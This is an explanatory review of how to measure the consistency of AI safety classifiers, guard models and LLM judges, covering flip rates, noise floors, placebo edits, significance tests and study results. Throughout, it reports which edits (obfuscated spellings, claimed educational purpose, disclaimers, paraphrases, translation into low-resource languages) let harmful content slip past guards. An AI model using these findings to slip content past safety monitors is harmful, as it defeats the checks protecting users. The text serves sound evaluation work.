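*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied metamorphic testing to software that filters abuse, spam and pornography. To find realistic edits, annotators read 2,000 messages from public datasets in English and Chinese. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, and thought the senders of 121 of these had deliberately altered the text to get past a filter. The researchers derived eleven metamorphic relations from these messages. Each relation specifies a kind of edit to the characters, words or sentences of a toxic message that should not stop the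 software from flagging it.

The error-finding rate in the MTTM tests is the share of edited messages that the software no longer flags, counting only messages that it flagged before the edit. The highest rates for any kind of edit were 83.9% for Google's service and 82.5% for Huawei's. For abusive messages, the rate for Google's service ranged from 19.4% to 83.9% across ten of the eleven kinds of edit, and the eleventh produced no errors in any of the software. Google's service flagged only 168 of 537 sexual messages before they were edited, so the rate excludes the 369 that it missed.

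The same team extended the method to text inside images. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes OASIS, which uses 21 relations drawn from a study of 5,000 images. The team tested services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The services detected an average of 97.8% of 150 ordinary toxic images, but some edits produced error-finding rates of 100%. For Google's service, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the edit and the type of content, so an average over all edits would depend mostly on which edits the researchers included.

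A changed verdict is an error only if the edit preserved the correct label. In the MTTM paper, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 44% of the test cases from earlier automatic tools had a changed meaning or faulty grammar. They had two annotators rate the toxicity of a sample of MTTM's edited messages, and the average score was 4.51 out of 5.

### Three flip rates

Suppose a test has N seed items, each with K variants. Let v(i,0) be the verdict on seed item i, and v(i,j) the verdict on its jth variant. Researchers use "flip rate" for at least three different quantities.

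Flip rate per variant = number of variants with v(i,j) ≠ v(i,0) / (N × K)

Share of seed items with at least one flip = number of seed items with v(i,j) ≠ v(i,0) for some j / N

Flip rate among items first judged correctly = number of variants with v(i,0) correct and v(i,j) ≠ v(i,0) / number of variants with v(i,0) correct

The second quantity grows with the number of variants. If each variant flips independently with probability p, the share of seed items with at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For a flip rate per variant of 2%, this gives:

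| Variants per seed item | Seed items with at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 20 | 33.2% |

In practice, flips are rarely independent. If the same 2% of seed items flipped on every variant, the share of items with at least one flip would stay at 2% no matter how many variants there were.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) contains examples of both patterns. It covers several judges, which are models that label other models' answers, usually to score a benchmark. One is a dedicated classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Four kinds of added text each flipped its verdicts on between 0.4% and 1.5% of the harmful answers it had caught, and 3.4% of the verdicts flipped at least once. The four rates add up to 3.8%, so the edits mostly flipped different verdicts. For a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, one edit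 flipped 83.0% of the verdicts. The share flipped by at least one edit was also 83.0%, so the other three edits flipped no additional verdicts.

The third quantity has a different denominator for each classifier. The 7-billion-parameter model initially caught only 47 harmful answers, and a smaller model from the same family caught 16, so their flip rates cover different sets of answers. A classifier that misses most harmful items from the start may therefore appear consistent, as Llama Guard 3 8B did in Young's study.

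Figures in *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) show how far the measures can diverge on the same data. The team tested eight judges, including the guard models Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench. They added fixed sentences before or after each answer without changing the answer itself. For an edit that claimed an educational purpose, Llama Guard 4's verdicts on the harmful answers were as follows.

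| | Flagged after the edit | Passed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the edit | 243 | 34 |
| Passed before the edit | 1 | 22 |

The flip rate was 11.7% (35/300) over all answers and 12.3% (34/277) among those first judged correctly. Recall fell by 11 points, from 92.3% to 81.3%. The three numbers are close because almost all the changes were from correct to incorrect. Adding a moralising final sentence instead made Llama Guard 4 flag 16 harmful answers that it had passed before, and no verdict changed in the other direction. For this edit, the flip rate was 5.3% over all answers and zero among those first judged correctly, and recall rose by 5.3 points.

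### The noise floor

Some classifiers give different verdicts on identical text, and the noise floor is how often this happens. Zhou and colleagues ran most of the judges three times on each unedited answer, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. The three verdicts disagreed for 0.5% of answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 1.5% with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 4.8% with DeepSeek-Chat. No edit flipped more than 3.5% of DeepSeek's correct verdicts, which is below its noise floor, so they concluded only that it was a noisy judge.

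A noise floor is comparable to a flip rate only if both use the same measure. If a classifier gives its less common verdict on an item with probability q per run, two runs differ with probability 2q(1 − q), but three runs are not unanimous with probability 3q(1 − q), which is 1.5 times as high. DeepSeek's 4.8% over three runs therefore corresponds to about 3.2% over two. This is 0.3 points below its highest flip rate, although the unconverted 4.8% is above it. With 300 answers, a 0.3-point gap is too small to mean anything. Similarly, the share of seed items that flip on at least one of ten variants needs to be compared with the share that flip on at least one of ten repeats of the original.

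Once the measures match, the simplest correction is subtraction:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the edit − flip rate when the original runs again

This is a good approximation when both rates are small and the edit doesn't itself make the classifier noisier. The second condition failed in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where adding a token refusal to the answers raised the rate at which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with itself from 0.5% to 10.0%. Running each variant several times shows how much of a flip rate comes from this noise. The edit flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts with one run per variant and 18.2% with the majority verdict of three runs, so most of the effect was systematic.

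Researchers who run models on their own machines can remove much of the random variation by always taking the most probable output. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four models that judge whether a passage supports a stereotype, and used this method for the open ones. They took each judge's verdict on the clean passage as its baseline, then introduced typos or informal spelling, or removed punctuation. At a moderate error level, the flip rate ranged from 0.7% to 12.3%, depending on the judge and the type of error. As Ryu and colleagues note, this measures whether the verdicts are stable, not whether they are right.

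### The placebo edit

Adding a paragraph that presents a request as fiction also makes the input longer and moves the request to a different position. A placebo edit reproduces these side effects without the feature under test. For the fiction paragraph, a suitable placebo is a neutral paragraph of the same length in the same place. In an invented example, the results might look like this:

| Comparison with the first verdict on the seed item | Flip rate | Interpretation |
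|---|---|---|
| Same text again | 1% | Noise floor |
| Neutral paragraph added | 3% | 2 points due to the extra text |
| Fiction paragraph added | 8% | 5 points due to the fiction |

The placebo, a neutral paragraph, has a 3% flip rate that already includes the 1% noise floor. To measure the effect of fiction, a tester should therefore subtract only the 3%, since subtracting the noise floor as well would count it twice. The results should still report the 2 points due to the neutral paragraph, because a classifier should not change its verdict over irrelevant text.

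Placebo effects can be large. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examines whether language models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions under apparent peer pressure. In a placebo that controlled for the length of the added text, six models changed an average of 19.7% of their initially correct answers. Without this control, the study would have attributed all those changes to peer pressure. Another placebo asserted a nonexistent answer option to check whether any answer-like text would have the same effect.

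### Testing the direction of the flips

A flip rate does not show whether an edit makes a classifier more lenient or more strict. The exact McNemar test looks only at the discordant pairs, the items whose verdict changed. If the edit has no effect on the overall share of flagged items, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Let b be the number of changes in one direction, c the number in the other, n = b + c, and m the smaller of b and c. When b and c differ, the two-sided p-value is

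p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1. The counts below come from Zhou and colleagues and cover the 300 harmful answers.

| Judge | Kind of added text | Flagged, then passed | Passed, then flagged | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Claimed educational purpose | 34 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Moralising final sentence | 0 | 16 | 0.00003 |
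| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Disclaimer | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reflection on ethics | 14 | 5 | 0.064 |

Testing many edits will produce some low p-values by chance. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 37%. Zhou and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. After this correction, the p-value for Claude is 0.018, which is still below 0.05.

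The last row shows why the amount and the direction of change need separate tests. Fourteen verdicts became more lenient and five became stricter, which is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini became more lenient overall. But when Zhou and colleagues compared flips after the edit with disagreements between repeat runs on the same answers, they counted 14 against 0, with a corrected p-value of 0.001. The edit did alter verdicts, though the direction of its effect remains uncertain. The McNemar test can't detect an edit that changes many verdicts equally in both directions.

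A low p-value does not prove that the classifier rates the edited text as safer. Llama Guard 4 had flagged 92% of the harmful answers before the edit, so an edit that changed its verdicts at random would also have moved more answers from flagged to passed than the reverse. Repeat runs are evidence against random changes in this case. The edit claiming an educational purpose flipped 12.3% of the correct verdicts on a single run, and 11.9% flipped on all three repeats.

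Ryu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using a balanced set of passages. Their judges labelled between 50% and 57% of the clean passages neutral, so scrambling would have produced roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Instead, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1.

### The margin of error

The McNemar test assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten variants of the same request are not independent, because whatever makes one borderline probably affects the others. Pooling all variants as if they were separate items will make the p-values too low and the margins of error too narrow.

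A bootstrap clustered by seed item accounts for the similarity among variants of the same item. The tester draws N seed items at random, with replacement, from the N in the test, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each time an item is drawn, the tester includes all its variants. The tester calculates the flip rate for this sample, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Zhou and colleagues used 5,000 bootstrap samples of answers.

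Suppose 200 seed items have ten variants each, and 100 of the 2,000 variants flip, a flip rate of 5% per variant. If the flips are scattered independently, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point either way. If all 100 flips come from ten seed items whose variants all flip, the margin is about 3 points. In that case, adding more variants of the same 200 seed items would not narrow the margin much.

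The bootstrap fails when there are no flips, because every resample also has none and the confidence interval has zero width. If none of 300 independent items flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### Why a low flip rate proves little

A classifier that labels every input "safe" gets a perfect score on any invariance test because its label never changes, but it detects no harmful inputs. Classifiers that rarely flag anything also benefit. If a classifier flags 2% of items before an edit and 2% after it, its flip rate (the share of items whose label changes) cannot exceed 4%.

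A study of medical imaging shows that a model can be consistent for the wrong reason. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested five versions of models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They asked each question in its original wording and in five paraphrases, and counted a flip if any paraphrase changed the answer. They then removed the X-ray and asked the original question again. On the PadChest dataset, a model called LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate of 1.5%, the lowest in the study. For 98.5% of the questions, it gave the same answer to every paraphrase and when the X-ray was removed. Its accuracy was 82.6%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 81%.

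Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, the flip rate had a correlation of −0.89 with the share of answers that were both consistent and unchanged without the image. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, since an answer that flips cannot count as consistent. Counting all answers that stay the same without the image, consistent or not, removes that link, and the correlation calculated from the published table is still about −0.83, though ten points from two model families are not many. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that a model ignored the image, because the image may have supported the answer the model would have guessed.

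Training a model for consistency can make it rely less on the image it is asked about. Sadanandan and Behzadan trained another model, MedGemma, to give similar answers to paraphrases. On a dataset with balanced answers, its flip rate fell from 42.9% to 4.1%, but the share of consistent answers that stayed the same when the image was removed rose from 25.5% to 78.6%. A model can easily pass a paraphrase test by answering from the question alone, and the training objective did not penalise this.

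The same risk exists in moderation. For MTTM, Wang and colleagues retrained an abuse detector on 300 edited messages that had fooled it, all labelled toxic. The error-finding rate, the share of edited messages that the detector misclassified, fell from 12.0–81.4% to 0–5.9%, while accuracy on the original test set barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.2%. The detector may have learned to recognise abuse despite the edits, or it may have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of abuse. The original test set would hardly reveal the latter if most of its messages have no such edits. Testing the detector on harmless messages with the same edits could distinguish the two explanations.

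### Two measures for contrast pairs

Contrast pairs expose a classifier that is consistent only because it does not respond to meaning. Since the two items have opposite correct labels, a good classifier must give them different verdicts. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, use two measures:

D = share of contrast pairs with different verdicts

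R = share of contrast pairs with both verdicts right

The two items in each pair have opposite correct verdicts. If D is the share of pairs in which the classifier gives different verdicts, and R is the share in which it gets both items right, then it gets both wrong in D − R of the pairs. In the remaining 1 − D, it gives both items the same verdict and gets one right. Its accuracy over all the items is therefore R + (1 − D)/2.

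| Classifier | D | R | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "safe" | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a fair coin for each item | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Saha and colleagues tested models on captioned images in which the harm comes from the combination of image and text. In one set of 457 pairs, changing the caption made the harmful item harmless. In a second set of 1,050 pairs, taken from a collection of hateful memes, changing the image did so. The best R was about 35% on the first set and 25% on the second, which is no better than random guessing.

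Comparing D with R also shows when an apparent gain in sensitivity comes partly from wrong answers. After Saha and colleagues trained one model with rewards for its reasoning, its D on the meme pairs rose from 18.5% to 30.9%, but its R rose only from 16.3% to 20.6%. The share of pairs it got backwards grew from 2.2% to 10.3%, which accounts for about two thirds of the rise in D.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar split for a judge that checks answers against written criteria. For each criterion, a language model wrote one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. Out of 493 pairs, the judge got both answers right in 186, got both wrong in 88, and gave both the same verdict in 219. The verdicts differed in 56% of pairs (D), but both were right in only 38% (R). Some of the 88 pairs may contain answers that did not satisfy or violate the criterion as intended, although the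 researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

In most of the failed pairs of film reviews from Gardner and colleagues, the model instead gave both reviews the same verdict. Its accuracy was 93.8% on original reviews and 84.2% on edited ones. Assuming that the first figure also holds for the reviews that the experts edited, the share of pairs with both right would be lowest, at about 78%, if the model never got both reviews in a pair wrong. The actual share was 77.8%, so it got both wrong in almost no pairs. In nearly every failed pair it missed the edit, most often by keeping its verdict on the original.

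*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that combines the two types of test. The tool rewrites a benchmark's answers, either to reverse the correct label or to change only layout, wording or length. It can also submit identical copies to measure noise. The published trial used ten or sixteen seed items per benchmark to limit cost. A judge that passes all ten could still fail on a quarter of similar items, so a trial this small can find gross faults but can't rank good judges.

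### What a consistency claim should report

At a minimum, readers need the following to interpret a claim that a classifier is consistent:

- the classifier's version, policy and threshold, and how the testers counted outputs without a readable verdict
- the number of seed items, the number and kinds of variants for each, and who checked that the edits preserved or reversed the label
- which flip rate the claim refers to, with the counts above and below the line
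- the noise floor in the same measure, and a placebo result if the edit added text
- the number of changes in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless items
- a margin of error that treats all variants of a seed item as one cluster
- the miss rate and false-alarm rate before and after the edits
- for contrast pairs, both the share with different verdicts and the share with both verdicts right

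## Does rewording or translation alone change the verdict?

Two recent studies appear to disagree about whether wording matters. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded the answers that six guard models were judging and reported flip rates as high as 83%. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) reworded users' requests in English and found that few verdicts changed, although translating the requests changed more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies calculated the flip rate and which part of the input they changed.

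### Paraphrased answers

Pinneri and Louizos, of Qualcomm AI Research, took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered the prompts, paraphrased each answer, and discarded any paraphrase it classified as having a different meaning. Each guard model then scored the original answers and their paraphrases from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with any score below 0.5 counted as unsafe.

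A label flip occurs when the guard's scores for an answer and one of its paraphrases fall on opposite sides of 0.5. The label flip rate is the share of sets (an answer and all its paraphrases) with at least one flip. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the sets into three bins by the guard's score for the original answer: confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 to 1).

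| Guard | Unsafe bin | Ambiguous bin | Safe bin | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% | 44.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% | 50.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% | 27.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% | 28.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% | 29.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% | 35.0% |

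Flips in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising, because a small change in score is enough to cross the threshold. Flips in the unsafe bin are more worrying, because in half of the sets that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently flagged, at least one paraphrase was labeled safe.

The reported average weights the three bins equally, although they differ enormously in size. Pinneri and Louizos don't state the sizes, but their percentages are precise enough to estimate them. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the figures fit 9 flips in 18 unsafe sets, 10 in 12 ambiguous sets, and 5 in about 2,020 safe sets. The paper also splits the same sets at 0.5 and reports flip rates of 59.09% below and 0.54% above, which fit 13 flips in 22 sets and 11 in about 2,030. Each split gives a total of 24 flips in about 2,050 sets, so the flip rate over all sets is about 1.2%, compared with the reported average of 44.5%.

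The 1.2% is low mainly because the guard passed about 99% of the answers, and nearly all of those still passed when reworded. The 22 flagged answers matter more for safety, and 13 of them (59%) had a paraphrase that passed. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 39% to 77%.

It is also unclear how many of the 22 were harmful, because the bins depend on the guard's own scores and the sets have no human labels. In one of the paper's examples, a guard scored the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41 and so labelled it unsafe. When a guard flags only 1% of a pool, some of the flags are probably false alarms triggered by the specific wording, and almost any rewording would remove them.

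### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

The same small model wrote the paraphrases and checked them. Pinneri and Louizos tested it as a checker on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the similarity threshold they adopted, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent (its precision), and it accepted only 57% of the equivalent pairs. The paper's main text reports precision above 90%, but the appendix shows precision that high only with a looser definition of equivalence or a very strict confidence cut-off that keeps few pairs. Probably more than 64% of the paraphrases the model accepted are equivalent, since it wrote them to preserve meaning, whereas about three quarters of the benchmark pairs were not equivalent.

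Still, some of the published examples change the meaning. In one, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The first sentence could be a call to shut out a group of people, while the second sounds like advice on security, so a different verdict may be correct.

Two smaller sets avoid this problem. People wrote different ways of refusing a request and different ways of agreeing with a user, and checked them by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95. Yet for at least one prompt, its score for "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" differed by 0.98 from its score for the standard refusal. Wording alone can therefore reverse a confident verdict, though this is probably rare, given the high averages.

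Pinneri and Louizos didn't subtract a noise floor. They read probabilities directly from models on their own machine, so repeat runs would probably have varied little. A placebo edit, such as an extra space, would have been a more useful control than repeat runs.

### Training a guard on its own paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to score paraphrases alike, without any human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the method works as follows:

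1. The guard scores every paraphrase, and the software converts each score p to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)).
2. The software measures how lopsided the values of z are, using their quartiles Q₁ and Q₃ and their median M: skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2M) / (Q₃ − Q₁).
3. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the shared target is the 25th percentile of the scores. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th.
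4. Training adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and the target.

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.35 and their median is 0.15, but the skew-adjusted target is 0.12, so the two high scores barely affect it. When Pinneri and Louizos used the mean as the target instead, flip rates fell further, but scores drifted upwards and accuracy dropped. Some guards no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe, which moved them closer to a classifier that is perfectly consistent because it labels everything safe.

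With the skew-adjusted target, accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labeled answers, rose for five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was 1.6 points. The reported average flip rate fell for every guard, including from 44.5% to 24.7% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

That fall is hard to interpret, because training also moves answers from one bin to another. Temperature scaling can move answers between bins without changing the verdict on any answer or paraphrase. It divides every log-odds value by the same constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, which moves the answer from the unsafe bin to the ambiguous one but leaves it below 0.5. In the paper's tests, temperature scaling still cut the average flip rate of Llama Guard 3 8B from 44.5% to 20.3%, a larger drop than the training produced.

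The flip rates split at 0.5 don't have this problem. For Llama Guard 3 8B, training lowered the rate among flagged answers from 59.1% to 50.0% but raised it among passed answers from 0.54% to 1.59%. The rate among passed answers rose for five of the six guards. If the test set stayed the same size, Llama Guard 3 8B had flips in about 30 sets of passed answers after training, compared with 24 sets of flagged and passed answers combined before training. Training made its flags more stable but probably increased the total number of inconsistent sets.

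Pinneri and Louizos then tested four styles that were not in the training data: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. Flip rates fell for all six guards in the unsafe bin but rose for three of them in the safe bin.

| Guard | Safe bin, ordinary paraphrases, before training | Safe bin, unseen styles, before training | Safe bin, unseen styles, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
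| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 11.5% | 10.2% |

The first two columns show that some kinds of rewording change the verdict far more often than others. Before training, unusual styles caused flips in 6% to 49% of the sets that the guards had confidently passed, while ordinary paraphrases did so in less than 1%.

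### Rewording only the user's request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work at the company Kontext, tested guards that check each action of an AI agent before the agent carries it out. The input to such a guard contains the user's request, the agent's earlier thoughts and actions, the results of those actions, and the proposed next action. Their benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has 1,220 steps from AgentDojo tasks, 868 labeled safe and 352 labeled unsafe. They changed only the user's request and kept every other character of the input the same.

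Each of the 58 different requests has six English rewordings: one with typos, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one long and polite, one casual, and one that a person wrote. It also has translations into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and a placebo version that differs only in spacing. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the translations and four of the English versions.

The checks were stricter than those of Pinneri and Louizos. Software confirmed that details such as file names, dates and amounts were preserved, and two other models compared each version with the original. One accepted 521 of the 522 English, German, French and Turkish versions, and the other accepted 516. A person also read all 522. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so for those languages the researchers relied on the two models and on translations back into English. They corrected four Amharic requests,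 including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner".

Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured the share of individual verdicts that changed and subtracted the share that changed under the placebo. The table shows these excess flip rates for ten of the 19 guards, averaged over the six English rewordings and over the available translations.

| Guard | Placebo flip rate | Excess, English rewording (points) | Excess, translation (points) |
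|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Safiron 8B | 0.4% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 2.4% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6% | 3.5 | 7.7 |

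The last four guards are built to check agents. The others are general-purpose models with a guard prompt, and none of these moved more than 1.4 points beyond its placebo when the text was reworded in English.

That limit applies to the average over six styles, but single styles had larger effects. Long, polite requests changed Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's verdicts 2.3 percentage points more often than the placebo did. They lowered its false-alarm rate by 4.8 points but raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3.0, so an average over guards would hide most of the effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo alone, which makes an effect of one or two points hard to detect.

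Translation had more effect, especially into languages with less training data. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess flip rate rose from 1.5 points in French and 2.1 in German to 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The guards also erred in different directions. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more of the safe steps when the request was in Amharic, whereas the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the unsafe steps. ShieldAgent changed the most verdicts but became more accurate, because its false-alarm rate fell in every language while its recall held roughly steady.

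A few requests account for much of the effect. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps that followed from one question about hotels in Paris, but 92% when the question was in Turkish. The researchers grouped steps by agent run when they calculated margins of error, but the same 58 requests recur across 589 runs, so they acknowledge that the margins are probably too narrow.

Translating only the request also creates an artificial mixture of languages, with a Swahili request beside an agent's thoughts in English. TS-Guard's excess flip rate under translation was 4.1 points on steps where the agent had largely restated the request in English and 2.4 points on the others, so some guards may be reacting to the mismatch. The effect could be smaller or larger if the agent also worked in Swahili.

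### A guard that ignores the request

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict under every rewording and translation. To find out why, Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran it again with the user's request removed from the input. All 3,660 verdicts on the original steps stayed the same. With or without the request, it caught 97.7% of the unsafe steps and wrongly blocked 1.2% of the safe ones, the best result in the study.

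A guard whose verdict depends only on the agent's actions and their results will pass any test that rewords or translates the request. Similarly, the chest X-ray model tested by Sadanandan and Behzadan gave steady answers that did not depend on the X-ray. Unlike that model, Gemini 3.8 Flash was also highly accurate, because on these steps the input contained enough evidence without the request. In about 60% of steps, the agent's recorded history contained most of the important words of the request.

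A guard needs the request when the same action, such as a payment, is right or wrong depending on who asked for it. Contrast pairs could test whether a guard uses the request by changing only whether the user had asked for the payment, while keeping the payment and the history the same, provided that the history did not reveal the answer. The study contains no such pairs, so it cannot show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash would use the request when it mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 was nearly as stable, but the study did not run it without the request, so the source of its stability is unknown.

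### Why the two studies differ

| | Pinneri and Louizos | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |
|---|---|---|
| Changed text | The answer under judgement | The user's request, with the action under judgement left as it was |
| Guards | Six content classifiers with 1 to 9 billion parameters | 19 guards, from small open models to frontier models |
| Flip measure | Sets with at least one flip, averaged equally over three bins | Individual verdicts that changed, minus the placebo rate |
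| Items near the threshold | One third of the average | Pooled with all other steps |
| Correct labels | None for the paraphrase sets | Safe or unsafe for every step |

The contrast in overall flip rates disappears when the measures are more comparable. Llama Guard 3 8B had a flip in about 1.2% of its sets, so its rate per paraphrase should be no higher than that. Before the placebo correction, most of the guards in the agent study changed more than 1.2% of their verdicts under English rewording.

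The results still differ for flagged items. Of the 22 answers that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged, 13 had a paraphrase that passed. In the agent study, English rewording significantly lowered recall in only one case, by 1.3 points for gpt-oss-120b with terse requests. Several of the guards caught nearly every unsafe step before the rewording, so they had too few misses for new catches to offset a large loss.

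The most likely reason is that the evidence of harm was in different places. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that might be harmful, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the request that came before the harmful action and left the action itself unchanged.

How close a text is to the threshold probably matters too. None of the sentences that Zhou and colleagues added to harmful answers flipped more than 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct flags. That is far below the rate in Llama Guard 3 8B's unsafe bin, which suggests that many of the flags in that bin were on borderline text, although the comparison is loose because Zhou and colleagues left the answers themselves unchanged.

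*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) shows the same sensitivity in chat models near the boundary. Models received five paraphrases of each dual-use prompt, which asked for information with both harmless and harmful uses. On average, 53% of the sets produced only safe answers, 21% only unsafe ones, and 25% a mixture. These figures describe the models' answers rather than a classifier's verdicts, and the 25% includes random variation between runs.

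### Translating the text under judgement

If it matters which text changes, translating the text being judged should change even strong models' verdicts. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested five general-purpose models by having each label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in Urdu and then in its own English translation. The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.0% with GPT-4o. The rates were higher for two small open models, at 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 31.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

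These rates are not directly comparable with those for guards. With three labels, a change from "hateful" to "offensive" counts as a changed verdict even though both might lead to removal, and the researchers did not measure a noise floor. They also report a narrower figure, the share of posts that a model labeled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English, which ranged from 2.4% for GPT-4o to 9.9% for Qwen.

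Much of the apparent language effect may come from word choice or translation errors. Kara-Isitt and colleagues repeated the test with three of the models on a sample of 125 posts, using two independent translation systems. The label changed between Urdu and English for 12% to 15% of posts with Google Translate, and for 19% to 25% with NLLB-200, an open translation model. The two English versions of a post received different labels in 14% to 23% of cases, depending on the model, so labels changed about as often between two English texts as between Urdu and English.

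Test items written by native speakers avoid that problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) uses hate-speech cases that native speakers wrote or checked in eleven languages. The hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. The harmless ones resemble hate speech on the surface, for example because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 means performance no better than chance.

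| Guard and measure | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, hateful cases missed | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, harmless cases flagged | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard 7B, hateful cases missed | 0.7% | 15.9% | 40.0% |
| PolyGuard 7B, harmless cases flagged | 60.7% | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| PolyGuard 7B, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

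PolyGuard misses far fewer hateful cases than Qwen3Guard in Arabic and Hindi, but mostly because it flags more of everything. Its AUROC in those languages is the same as Qwen3Guard's. Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84 in English, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and not at all in Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues warn that when a test covers many languages, the gap between the best and worst will look large by chance. If a guard had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show a gap of 9.2 points on average. Qwen3Guard's miss rate differs by 68 points between its best and worst languages, far more than chance would explain. This gap does not measure how often translation flips a verdict, because the cases are not translations of one another. The test also used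 the guards outside their intended purpose, which is to judge requests to chatbots.

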